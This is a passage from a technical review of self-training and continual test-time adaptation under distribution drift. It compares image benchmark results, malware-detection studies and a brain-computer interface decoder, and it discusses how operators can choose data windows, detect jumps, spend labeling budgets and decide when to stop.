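RoTTA, a teacher-student method with a memory of recent images, was less accurate than the source model on all three levels (Easy, Medium and Hard), as were ViDA and PALM. CoTTA was less accurate on Easy and Medium. EATA, which updates only on confident and varied predictions, and three other methods were less accurate only on Hard. The source model gets almost nothing right on Hard, so methods that fall below it there lose little accuracy. The gap to ROID, which keeps mixing the source weights back into the model and reaches 12.5% on Hard, is larger.

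RoTTA and CoTTA did much better on an abrupt stream of 750,000 ImageNet-C images, reaching 29.1% and 35.5% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the source model. The smooth stream was more damaging, but it was also longer. Length seems to matter more than smoothness, though no experiment here varies one while holding the other fixed.

### Frozen and moving teachers

A moving-average teacher is supposed to prevent collapse by changing slowly. Each update sets its weights to β times their old values plus (1 − β) times the student's weights, usually with β = 0.999. After n updates, the source weights' share of the teacher is βⁿ. One run through ImageNet-C takes about 1,170 batches of 64, which reduces that share to 31%. After 20 runs it is practically zero, and the teacher consists of weights that the student learned from earlier teacher labels.

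Sójka and colleagues tested this by freezing the teacher's weights. They kept only the loss functions of CoTTA and AdaContrast and removed the other safeguards. CoTTA's consistency loss trains the student to match the teacher's predictions when each gets a differently altered version of the same image. The table shows the student's accuracy in percent. The results for recalculated normalization come from a separate experiment in the same paper.

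| Loss | Teacher | ImageNet-C once | ImageNet-C 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | none | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| None (recalculated normalization) | none | 31.4 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| Consistency | moving | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency | frozen | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive | moving | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive | frozen | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

There is almost no difference between moving and frozen teachers in a single run, but over 20 runs and on CCC, only the moving teachers lose most of their accuracy.

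Freezing prevented the collapse, but the student learned little or nothing useful with the consistency loss. Its accuracy was no better than that of a model that only recalculates its normalization statistics at a batch size of 64. This comparison is approximate because Sójka and colleagues don't state the batch size for the teacher experiment. The contrastive loss did add 4 to 5.5 points.

They also froze the teachers in four complete methods, including CoTTA and AdaContrast, and tested them on five long streams with two batch sizes. Accuracy was at least one point below the source model in 21 of the 40 cases with moving teachers, but in only three with frozen teachers.

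A slower moving average only postpones the problem. With β = 0.9999, CoTTA beat its frozen version over 20 repetitions of the CIFAR-10-C sequence but did much worse than it over 100.

### Why gradual self-training needs a moving labeler

Frozen teachers seem to contradict the results of Kumar and colleagues. In their experiments on rotated digits and their example of two clusters moving along a line, gradual self-training worked only because each new classifier labeled the next domain.

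The likely explanation is that corruption streams stay within the source model's range, while rotated digits move beyond it. The worst corruption limits how far a photo can get from a clean one, and the stream keeps returning to similar conditions, whereas the digits only move farther away. This is an inference, because Sójka and colleagues didn't test data that move steadily in one direction, but it can be checked against some of the evidence.

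One check is whether a model can adapt to the new data directly from the source, without intermediate data. On the digits, direct adaptation gained only one point. On ImageNet-C, recalculating the normalization statistics raised accuracy from 18.0% to 31.4%, and the contrastive loss with a frozen teacher reached 35.4%. The source model's raw accuracy is lower on ImageNet-C (18%) than on the digits (32%), but it is 180 times the rate of guessing among ImageNet-C's 1,000 classes and only about three times the rate of guessing among the ten digits.

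The frozen teacher's weights are fixed, but its normalization statistics still follow the incoming data. When Sójka and colleagues fixed those as well, frozen CoTTA fell from 35.4% to 17.6% on the repeated ImageNet-C stream, and frozen AdaContrast fell from 40.4% to 24.8%. New statistics can correct a change in brightness or contrast throughout a network, but there is little reason to expect them to undo a rotation.

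Other results don't fit a simple version of the explanation. The full CoTTA method with a moving teacher reached 52.8% accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C stream, and freezing its teacher cut this to 35.4%. The moving teacher therefore learned something useful that the source model didn't have. With batches of 10 instead of 64, however, freezing helped more than it had hurt, because the moving version dropped to 3.8% while the frozen one reached 27.6%.

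Sójka and colleagues also added random noise to the source model's weights. The versions with a frozen teacher held up as well as those with a moving teacher, or better, though the noise should have hurt them more if a frozen teacher needs a good source model. But this random damage is different from what happens with the traveling clusters, where the classifier makes the same mistake on every example in a new region.

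Running frozen and moving teachers on slowly rotating digits would test the explanation directly. If it is right, the frozen teacher should do better than the moving one on the corruption streams and worse on the digits.

### Resetting the model

Developers can also limit the damage by periodically returning the model to its source weights. Press and colleagues proposed RDumb, which resets everything every 1,000 updates. Accuracy drops after each reset because the model has to adapt again, and the resets follow a fixed schedule whether or not the model is deteriorating.

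Lim and colleagues developed ASR, which chooses when to reset and how much of the network to reset. It averages the network's raw outputs over a batch, converts the average into class probabilities p, and calculates

C = Σ p · ln p

With 1,000 classes, C is −6.9 if the average prediction is spread evenly and 0 if it falls entirely on one class. ASR resets layers when C rises above its running average, and it resets more of them the further C is above that average. It starts from the output because wrong labels tend to damage the layers there first. An extra term in the loss then pulls the weights that mattered most for earlier data back toward their average values over the stream.

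On CCC, ROID with ASR reached 51.4% accuracy on Easy, 42.8% on Medium and 22.2% on Hard, compared with 49.7%, 40.1% and 15.4% for ROID with RDumb. On part of the benchmark, ASR reached 21.4% on Hard, but 17.2% with a fixed reset schedule and 16.0% when every reset covered the whole network. When Lim and colleagues made each corruption last for a random time, RDumb lowered ROID's accuracy on Hard from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

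Resets, like frozen teachers, rely on the source model remaining a good starting point. This seems to hold on CCC-Hard, where ROID does better when it regularly returns to the source weights, even though the source model gets only 1.3% of the images right. For the two traveling clusters, however, a full reset after ten steps would make the classifier label everything positive, and self-training would never correct the error.

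### Streams dominated by a few classes

Predictions concentrated on a few classes are a warning sign only if the data aren't similarly concentrated. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) builds streams from ImageNet-C in which 50 of the 1,000 classes supply about 84% of the images, and those 50 classes change with each corruption.

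The experiment compared a teacher-student method with and without SCALAR, a module that balances the pseudo-labels across classes. SCALAR stores the teacher's last 1,024 predictions, rescales them so that every class gets about the same total probability, and trains the student partly on the result. The table shows average accuracy in percent for three adaptation speeds, which depend on the learning rate and how quickly the teacher follows the student.

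| Adaptation speed | Without SCALAR | With SCALAR |
|---|---|---|
| High | 13.2 | 51.9 |
| Medium | 51.7 | 57.1 |
| Low | 52.5 | 50.9 |

When adaptation was fast, the method without SCALAR collapsed in two of three runs, and its accuracy on clean photos afterwards averaged 24%, compared with 79% with SCALAR. Slowing the adaptation worked about as well as balancing the labels, and at low speed the balancing was slightly harmful. But a developer without labels can't easily tell which speed is safe.

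In a longer test, the same 50 classes dominated all five passes through the corruptions. The accuracy of EATA, which already filters its samples for variety, fell from 41.9% in the first pass to 21.4% in the fifth. With SCALAR, it stayed at about 51%.

Balancing has a downside when the other classes are really gone. Amar and Lindenbaum removed 950 classes entirely and used a cautious learning rate. EATA alone improved from 48.8% to 55.8% over five passes as it specialized in the remaining 50 classes, while EATA with SCALAR reached only 51.3%. At a higher learning rate, EATA alone collapsed in one of two runs, and adding SCALAR prevented the collapse. So the right choice depends on whether the missing classes will come back, which we can't tell from the unlabeled stream.

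### How long a test has to be

In some tests, continual adaptation does not collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran recalculated normalization, Tent and EATA on a stream of 256 batches from CIFAR-10-C, cycling through six corruptions without resets. None of the three methods lost accuracy. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the noise returned 160 batches later.

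That stream is too short to settle the question. In the experiments of Sójka and colleagues, Tent reached 77.8% accuracy on a single run through the CIFAR-10-C sequence, about 2,300 batches. Over 20 runs, about 47,000 batches, it averaged 20.1%, below the source model's 56.5%. Both papers used the same type of network and the same learning rate. Guha Majumdar and Saha list the short stream among their limitations.

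They also compared each method with the source model on 75 combinations of corruption and severity, resetting the model each time. Adaptation helped most where the corruption did the most damage. On the strongest impulse noise, Tent raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%. But each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 cases, nearly all of them mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus on which the source model was already at least 90% accurate. Tent lost 1.1 points on the mildest brightness change. A gradual drift begins with mild changes like these, so a model that adapts from the first day risks losing accuracy before it has much to gain.

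### What about text?

All the experiments above use images. Maharana and colleagues mention emerging work on language but leave it out of their survey. The image results may not carry over to language models, because much of the gain on corrupted photos comes from recalculating batch normalization statistics, and most language models don't have batch normalization layers.

The closest comparison in these experiments is a vision transformer, which has no batch normalization either. On the repeated ImageNet-C stream, Sójka and colleagues got 39.8% from the unadapted transformer and 43.5% from the best of eight adapted versions. They used true labels to choose the learning rates.

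## What has happened on data that drifts over months and years?

Self-training has recovered part of the accuracy that models lose to years of drift, but in one long test a detector that kept learning only from its own labels ended up worse than one that never changed. That test comes from malware detection (telling malicious programs from benign ones), which has some of the best dated records. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store, while an average company can review about 80 by hand.

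### DroidEvolver and self-poisoning

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *DroidEvolver*, built a detector of malicious Android apps from five linear models that update themselves with pseudo-labels. The models' joint prediction serves as the pseudo-label, and any model that strays from the group retrains to agree with it. The detector was first trained on 6,286 apps from 2011, then tested on 57,539 apps from the next five years. Its F1 score was 95.3% and fell by only about 1% a year. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged apps that are malicious and the share of malicious apps that are flagged.

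Just over half of the 68,016 apps were malicious, whereas most Android apps in the wild are benign. *TESSERACT* (2024) lists unrealistic ratios of this kind as a common bias in malware research. The table shows the effect of the ratio for a detector that always catches 95% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones.

| Malicious share of all apps | Malicious share of flagged apps | F1 |
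|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% | 79% |
| 4% | 44% | 60% |

For self-training, the middle column matters more than the score because the flagged apps become the malware pseudo-labels. In the last row, more than half of those labels are wrong.

Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues tested DroidEvolver without these biases in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (2021), and its performance dropped suddenly and severely. Malware researchers call this kind of error accumulation self-poisoning. Kan and colleagues proposed an improved version, DroidEvolver++, but according to *ADAPT* it still deteriorates quickly when it relies on pseudo-labels alone.

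*ADAPT* tests DroidEvolver++, which uses self-training, and an unadapted XGBoost model, a standard type of model that combines many decision trees. The unadapted model had the higher F1 on all five data sets, with 44.9% against 34.7% on one set of Android apps and 97.9% against 60.8% on PDF files. Part of that gap may exist because DroidEvolver++ uses linear models, and not because it self-trains.

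### Different rules for the two classes

Malware drifts more than ordinary apps because its writers try to evade detection, so as the data drifts, detectors err mostly by missing malware. *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) uses this pattern to choose pseudo-labels. Because false alarms are rare, a low-confidence "malware" prediction is usually right, while a low-confidence "benign" prediction is often wrong. MORPH therefore picks malware pseudo-labels at random from all malware predictions above a low confidence cutoff, and adds an equal number of its most confident benign predictions.

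ADAPT, by some of the same researchers, keeps this asymmetry. It updates the detector once a month:

1. The current model labels the month's apps and keeps the labels above a cutoff. For one Android data set, the best starting cutoffs were 0.63 to 0.70 for malware and 0.96 to 0.98 for benign apps. Each cutoff then moves toward the model's average confidence in that class.
2. ADAPT makes altered copies of apps by replacing some features with values from other apps of the same class. It keeps a copy only if the model still gives it the same label.
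3. It blends pairs of examples and their labels, which makes the model's confidence a better guide to its accuracy.
4. The model retrains on the month's pseudo-labels, the altered and blended examples, and the original human-labeled data.

Gradual self-training uses the human labels only for its first classifier, so step 4 is an important difference.

The table shows the average monthly F1 of XGBoost in percent. In the last column, the model retrains on true labels instead of pseudo-labels.

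| Data set | Labeled data from | Tested on | No adaptation | ADAPT | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android) | 2019 | July 2020 to Dec. 2021 | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| APIGraph (Android) | 2012 | July 2013 to Dec. 2018 | 66.5 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| BODMAS (Windows) | Oct. to Dec. 2019 | Apr. to Sept. 2020 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| EMBER (Windows) | Jan. 2018 | Feb. to Dec. 2018 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
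| PDF files | two weeks in 2012 | six weeks in 2012 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

ADAPT closed about half of the gap between no adaptation and using true labels on Drebin, and a third on APIGraph. The Drebin detector was still poor, missing 57% of malicious apps, compared with 66% without adaptation. On APIGraph, the share of missed malware fell from 43% to 22%, but false alarms rose from 1.0% to 2.3% of benign apps. The Windows and PDF detectors had little lost performance to recover. ADAPT beat the true-label version on EMBER, probably because it used altered and blended examples, which the true-label version didn't.

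The researchers used true labels from the six months after the training year to choose ADAPT's settings for the Android data. An operator who had those labels could also train on them, so the unadapted model in the table is a weak baseline.

#### Without the original labels

One experiment in *ADAPT* comes close to pure gradual self-training, because XGBoost trained only on pseudo-labeled data after the first model. On Drebin, its F1 in the first year was 11.3 points above the unadapted model's and only 1.8 points below the full method's. On APIGraph, the gain in the first 18 months was just 0.8 points. Over longer periods the average fell to 61.2%, compared with 66.5% for the unadapted model, which counts as collapse under the definition used here.

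The original labels turned the long-run loss into a gain, but errors still built up. With those labels, ADAPT's scores on APIGraph were fairly stable for two years, but the share of benign apps among those it pseudo-labeled as malware kept growing, especially after the fourth year.

### Starting again from the same labels

*LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) avoids chaining models from month to month. It trains new models every month on the same labeled programs from March to May 2024 and the latest month's unlabeled ones, so the previous month's mistakes don't carry over. This is a more elaborate form of direct adaptation, repeated as the source data get older.

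LFreeDA first turns each program's bytes into a small gray image. A network learns features that look the same in labeled and unlabeled programs but keep the information needed to rebuild the image. The network then labels the new programs. LFreeDA keeps a label only if the network's confidence is at least 95% and the program isn't an outlier within its predicted class. This filtering raised the accuracy of the labels from 79.8% to 88.2% and kept 61% of the programs. Finally, a separate detector trains on the old and new labels, using each program's control-flow graph, a map of the paths its instructions can take.

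Over five monthly updates up to December 2024, the detector averaged 82% accuracy. It scored 7.6 and 12.6 points above two unadapted models, and 2.8 and 4 points below the same models when given true labels for every new program. An earlier method reached the same accuracy with 300 labeled new samples, but over only two updates.

Only the malware drifted in this test, because Li and Bertino took the benign programs from clean Windows installations and those programs have no dates. There were about two benign programs for each malicious one, so labeling every program benign would give about 67% accuracy.

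LFreeDA did much worse on a data set with a single jump between old and new samples. It reached 52.9% when classifying programs as benign or as one of seven malware families. A method given ten true labels per class did better. Li and Bertino attribute the result to small classes and recommend at least 244 unlabeled samples per class. That number is a rough guide, since only two of the eight classes in the test had that many. The jump itself may also have contributed to the poor result.

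The main experiments compare LFreeDA with other one-step methods, but not with ADAPT or gradual self-training, so it is unclear whether adapting to the months in order would have helped.

### Was the malware drift gradual?

Android apps probably don't drift gradually in the sense that Theorem 3.2 needs. *ADAPT* measured how far each month's apps were from the training data, and the distance grew steadily over the first test year. But the theorem depends on the farthest that any example moves from one month to the next. The distance from the training data can also grow smoothly when each month adds a few examples that are far from that data, as in the mixture of upright and rotated digits on which gradual self-training failed.

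In the 2024 Windows data, 27% to 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. A new family doesn't have to develop from an old one in small steps.

The features also rule out very small steps. Drebin describes an app by 16,978 yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for a certain permission. Changing one feature moves an app a distance of 1, and changing 25 moves it a distance of 5. The theorem could still apply if the margin were larger than the distance moved, but none of these papers measured the margin.

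The classes probably did not stay separate either. *DRMD* describes malware as adapting to mimic benign apps, which pushes the two classes together. Even with true labels, XGBoost reached an F1 of only 68.3% on Drebin. This is consistent with overlapping classes, though it may also reflect changes in the apps between retraining and testing.

New families may do less harm than the theory suggests, because many of them resemble older malware. In one test in *ADAPT*, researchers trained a classifier on ten malware families and a benign class from the EMBER data, then gave it samples from the five most common unknown families of each month. It classified only 9.8% of these samples as benign and assigned the rest to families it knew. Those family labels were wrong, but a detector that only has to separate malicious from benign would have been right. This similarity probably explains more of ADAPT's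 success than small steps do.

### Correction from outside the chain

Brain-computer interfaces drift too. Electrodes in the brain record signals from nearby neurons, and a decoder turns them into text. The recordings change over days, so the user normally has to stop and produce known sentences to recalibrate the decoder. In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Fan and colleagues (2023) instead used the decoder's own text, corrected by a language model, as pseudo-labels. They retrained the decoder on these while the participant kept using it. Decoding accuracy stayed at about 94% over 403 days with one participant, who was attempting to write by hand.

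This problem is easier than malware detection because the set of letters doesn't change and nobody is trying to disguise one letter as another. The language model's knowledge of English doesn't depend on the electrodes, so it can catch errors that the decoder would repeat with confidence, but not errors that turn one sensible sentence into another. The study had only one participant, so its results don't show how often the method would work for other people.

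Malware has no equivalent of grammar, but analysts can label a few apps. In another experiment, ADAPT received 50 labels a month, which is less than one day's work at the review rate cited in *DRMD*. The table shows F1 in percent.

| XGBoost with | Drebin | APIGraph |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, no new labels | 57.1 | 73.2 |
| 50 random labels a month | 62.5 | 79.2 |
| Labels for the 50 least certain apps | 81.3 | 88.7 |
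| Labels for the 50 least certain apps, and ADAPT | 81.7 | 89.4 |

Fifty well-chosen labels helped far more than all the pseudo-labels, and adding the pseudo-labels to them gained less than a point. These labels also gave better results than those in the "true labels" column of the earlier table, presumably because the chosen labels accumulate from month to month, while the models in that column seem to have used only the latest month's labels.

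In both fields, the chain worked best when something other than the model corrected it. None of these studies varied step size independently of the amount of outside correction, so they can't show how much small steps help by themselves.

### What an operator can do

#### Choose how much data to use

An update can use the last week of data or the last year. A longer window contains more examples, but the older ones are out of date. If the distribution moves by Δ with every example, the error from a window of r examples is roughly 1/√r + rΔ, leaving out constants. It is smallest at

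r = [1/(2Δ)]^(2/3)

This gives about 290 examples for Δ = 0.0001 and about 1,360 for a drift ten times slower.

Operators rarely know Δ, the size of the drift. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give an algorithm that doesn't need it and prove that its error is almost the same as if it knew Δ in advance. The guarantee assumes independent observations, and applying it to a classifier's error also requires true labels. With pseudo-labels, it would only show that the classifier fits the pseudo-labels well.

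Gradual self-training has a similar trade-off, since a longer window reduces the sampling term in Theorem 3.2 but makes each step bigger.

#### Look for jumps

Most label-free drift detectors use distribution distances or statistical tests to compare incoming data with reference data. *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real Time* calls most of them slow and ineffective for deep networks that process large streams of images or text.

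Operators of a self-training chain should compare each batch with the previous one as well as with the original training data, because a single large shift between batches can make self-training fail. A statistical test for shifts in the inputs can limit the rate of false alarms, but it can't show whether examples crossed the decision boundary. It also misses changes in the labeling rule that leave the input distribution unchanged. After an alarm, the safest response is to stop self-training until some true labels arrive.

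#### Spend a small labeling budget

The malware results suggest labeling the examples the model is least certain about, which is also where the theory predicts new errors. But this won't find malware that the model confidently classifies as benign. Labeling randomly chosen apps can find it, though slowly, because only about 4% of the Drebin test apps are malicious, so 50 random apps contain about two malicious ones.

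In *WISE-ATTA*, Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) studied when to ask for labels in continual test-time adaptation. Their method counts the confident predictions in each batch of 64 images and asks for a label when the count is high compared with recent batches, rather than when the model is weakest. They reason that a single correction takes hold more reliably while the model is fairly stable. If the method is using labels more slowly than its budget allows, it becomes less selective. Within the chosen batch, it requests a label for the image on which the model disagrees most with a slowly updated average of its past versions.

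On ImageNet-C, with one corruption after another and no resets, a method that used one label per batch had an average error of 53.3%, compared with 56.9% for the best method without labels and 53.7% for a competing method that used three labels per batch. Labeling even fewer images, one in every fifth batch (one in 320), cut a vision transformer's error on sketches of ImageNet objects from 66.8% to 59.1%.

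In one comparison by Huzaifa and colleagues, choosing the most uncertain images to label did worst, the opposite of the malware result. This is probably because the malware detector retrains on all its labels together, while here each label is used for one small update. They do not prove a bound on the error. They also found that methods of this kind get much worse when labels arrive late, which is normal in malware analysis.

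#### Decide when to stop

Rodemann and Bailie (2025), in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data*, derive a stopping rule for algorithms that choose their own training data. They bound how far the training data can move from the original labeled sample as pseudo-labels replace true ones, then use that distance to bound the loss. The result holds for all rounds at once, so an operator can check it after every round.

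Their example is a classifier with two features that predicts pipeline failures. It starts from 10,000 labeled examples and replaces one per round. After T rounds, with 95% confidence, the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most

0.163 + √6 · [1 − (9,999/10,000)^T]

The first term comes from the limited size of the original sample, and the second from the pseudo-labels. To keep the total below 0.2, the operator has to stop after 153 pseudo-labels. Under the same formula, the operator could use about 5,200 pseudo-labels with 100,000 labeled examples, and none with 5,000.

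This guarantee applies only to the distribution that the original labels came from, so it limits the harm from self-training on old data but gives no assurance about new data that has drifted. The conditions behind the example also require soft labels for classification, and self-training on soft labels can leave a classifier unchanged.

A simpler check works under drift if the operator can label some examples. The operator keeps the unadapted model running and labels only examples on which it disagrees with the adapted one. With two classes, exactly one of the models is right each time. If the adapted model is right on 35 of 50 randomly chosen disagreements, chance is an unlikely explanation, since two equally accurate models would produce a result that lopsided less than 1% of the time. If the adapted model is wrong on most of them, it has collapsed and the operator should go back to the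 unadapted one. The check covers only the period that the examples come from, so the operator has to repeat it as the data change.
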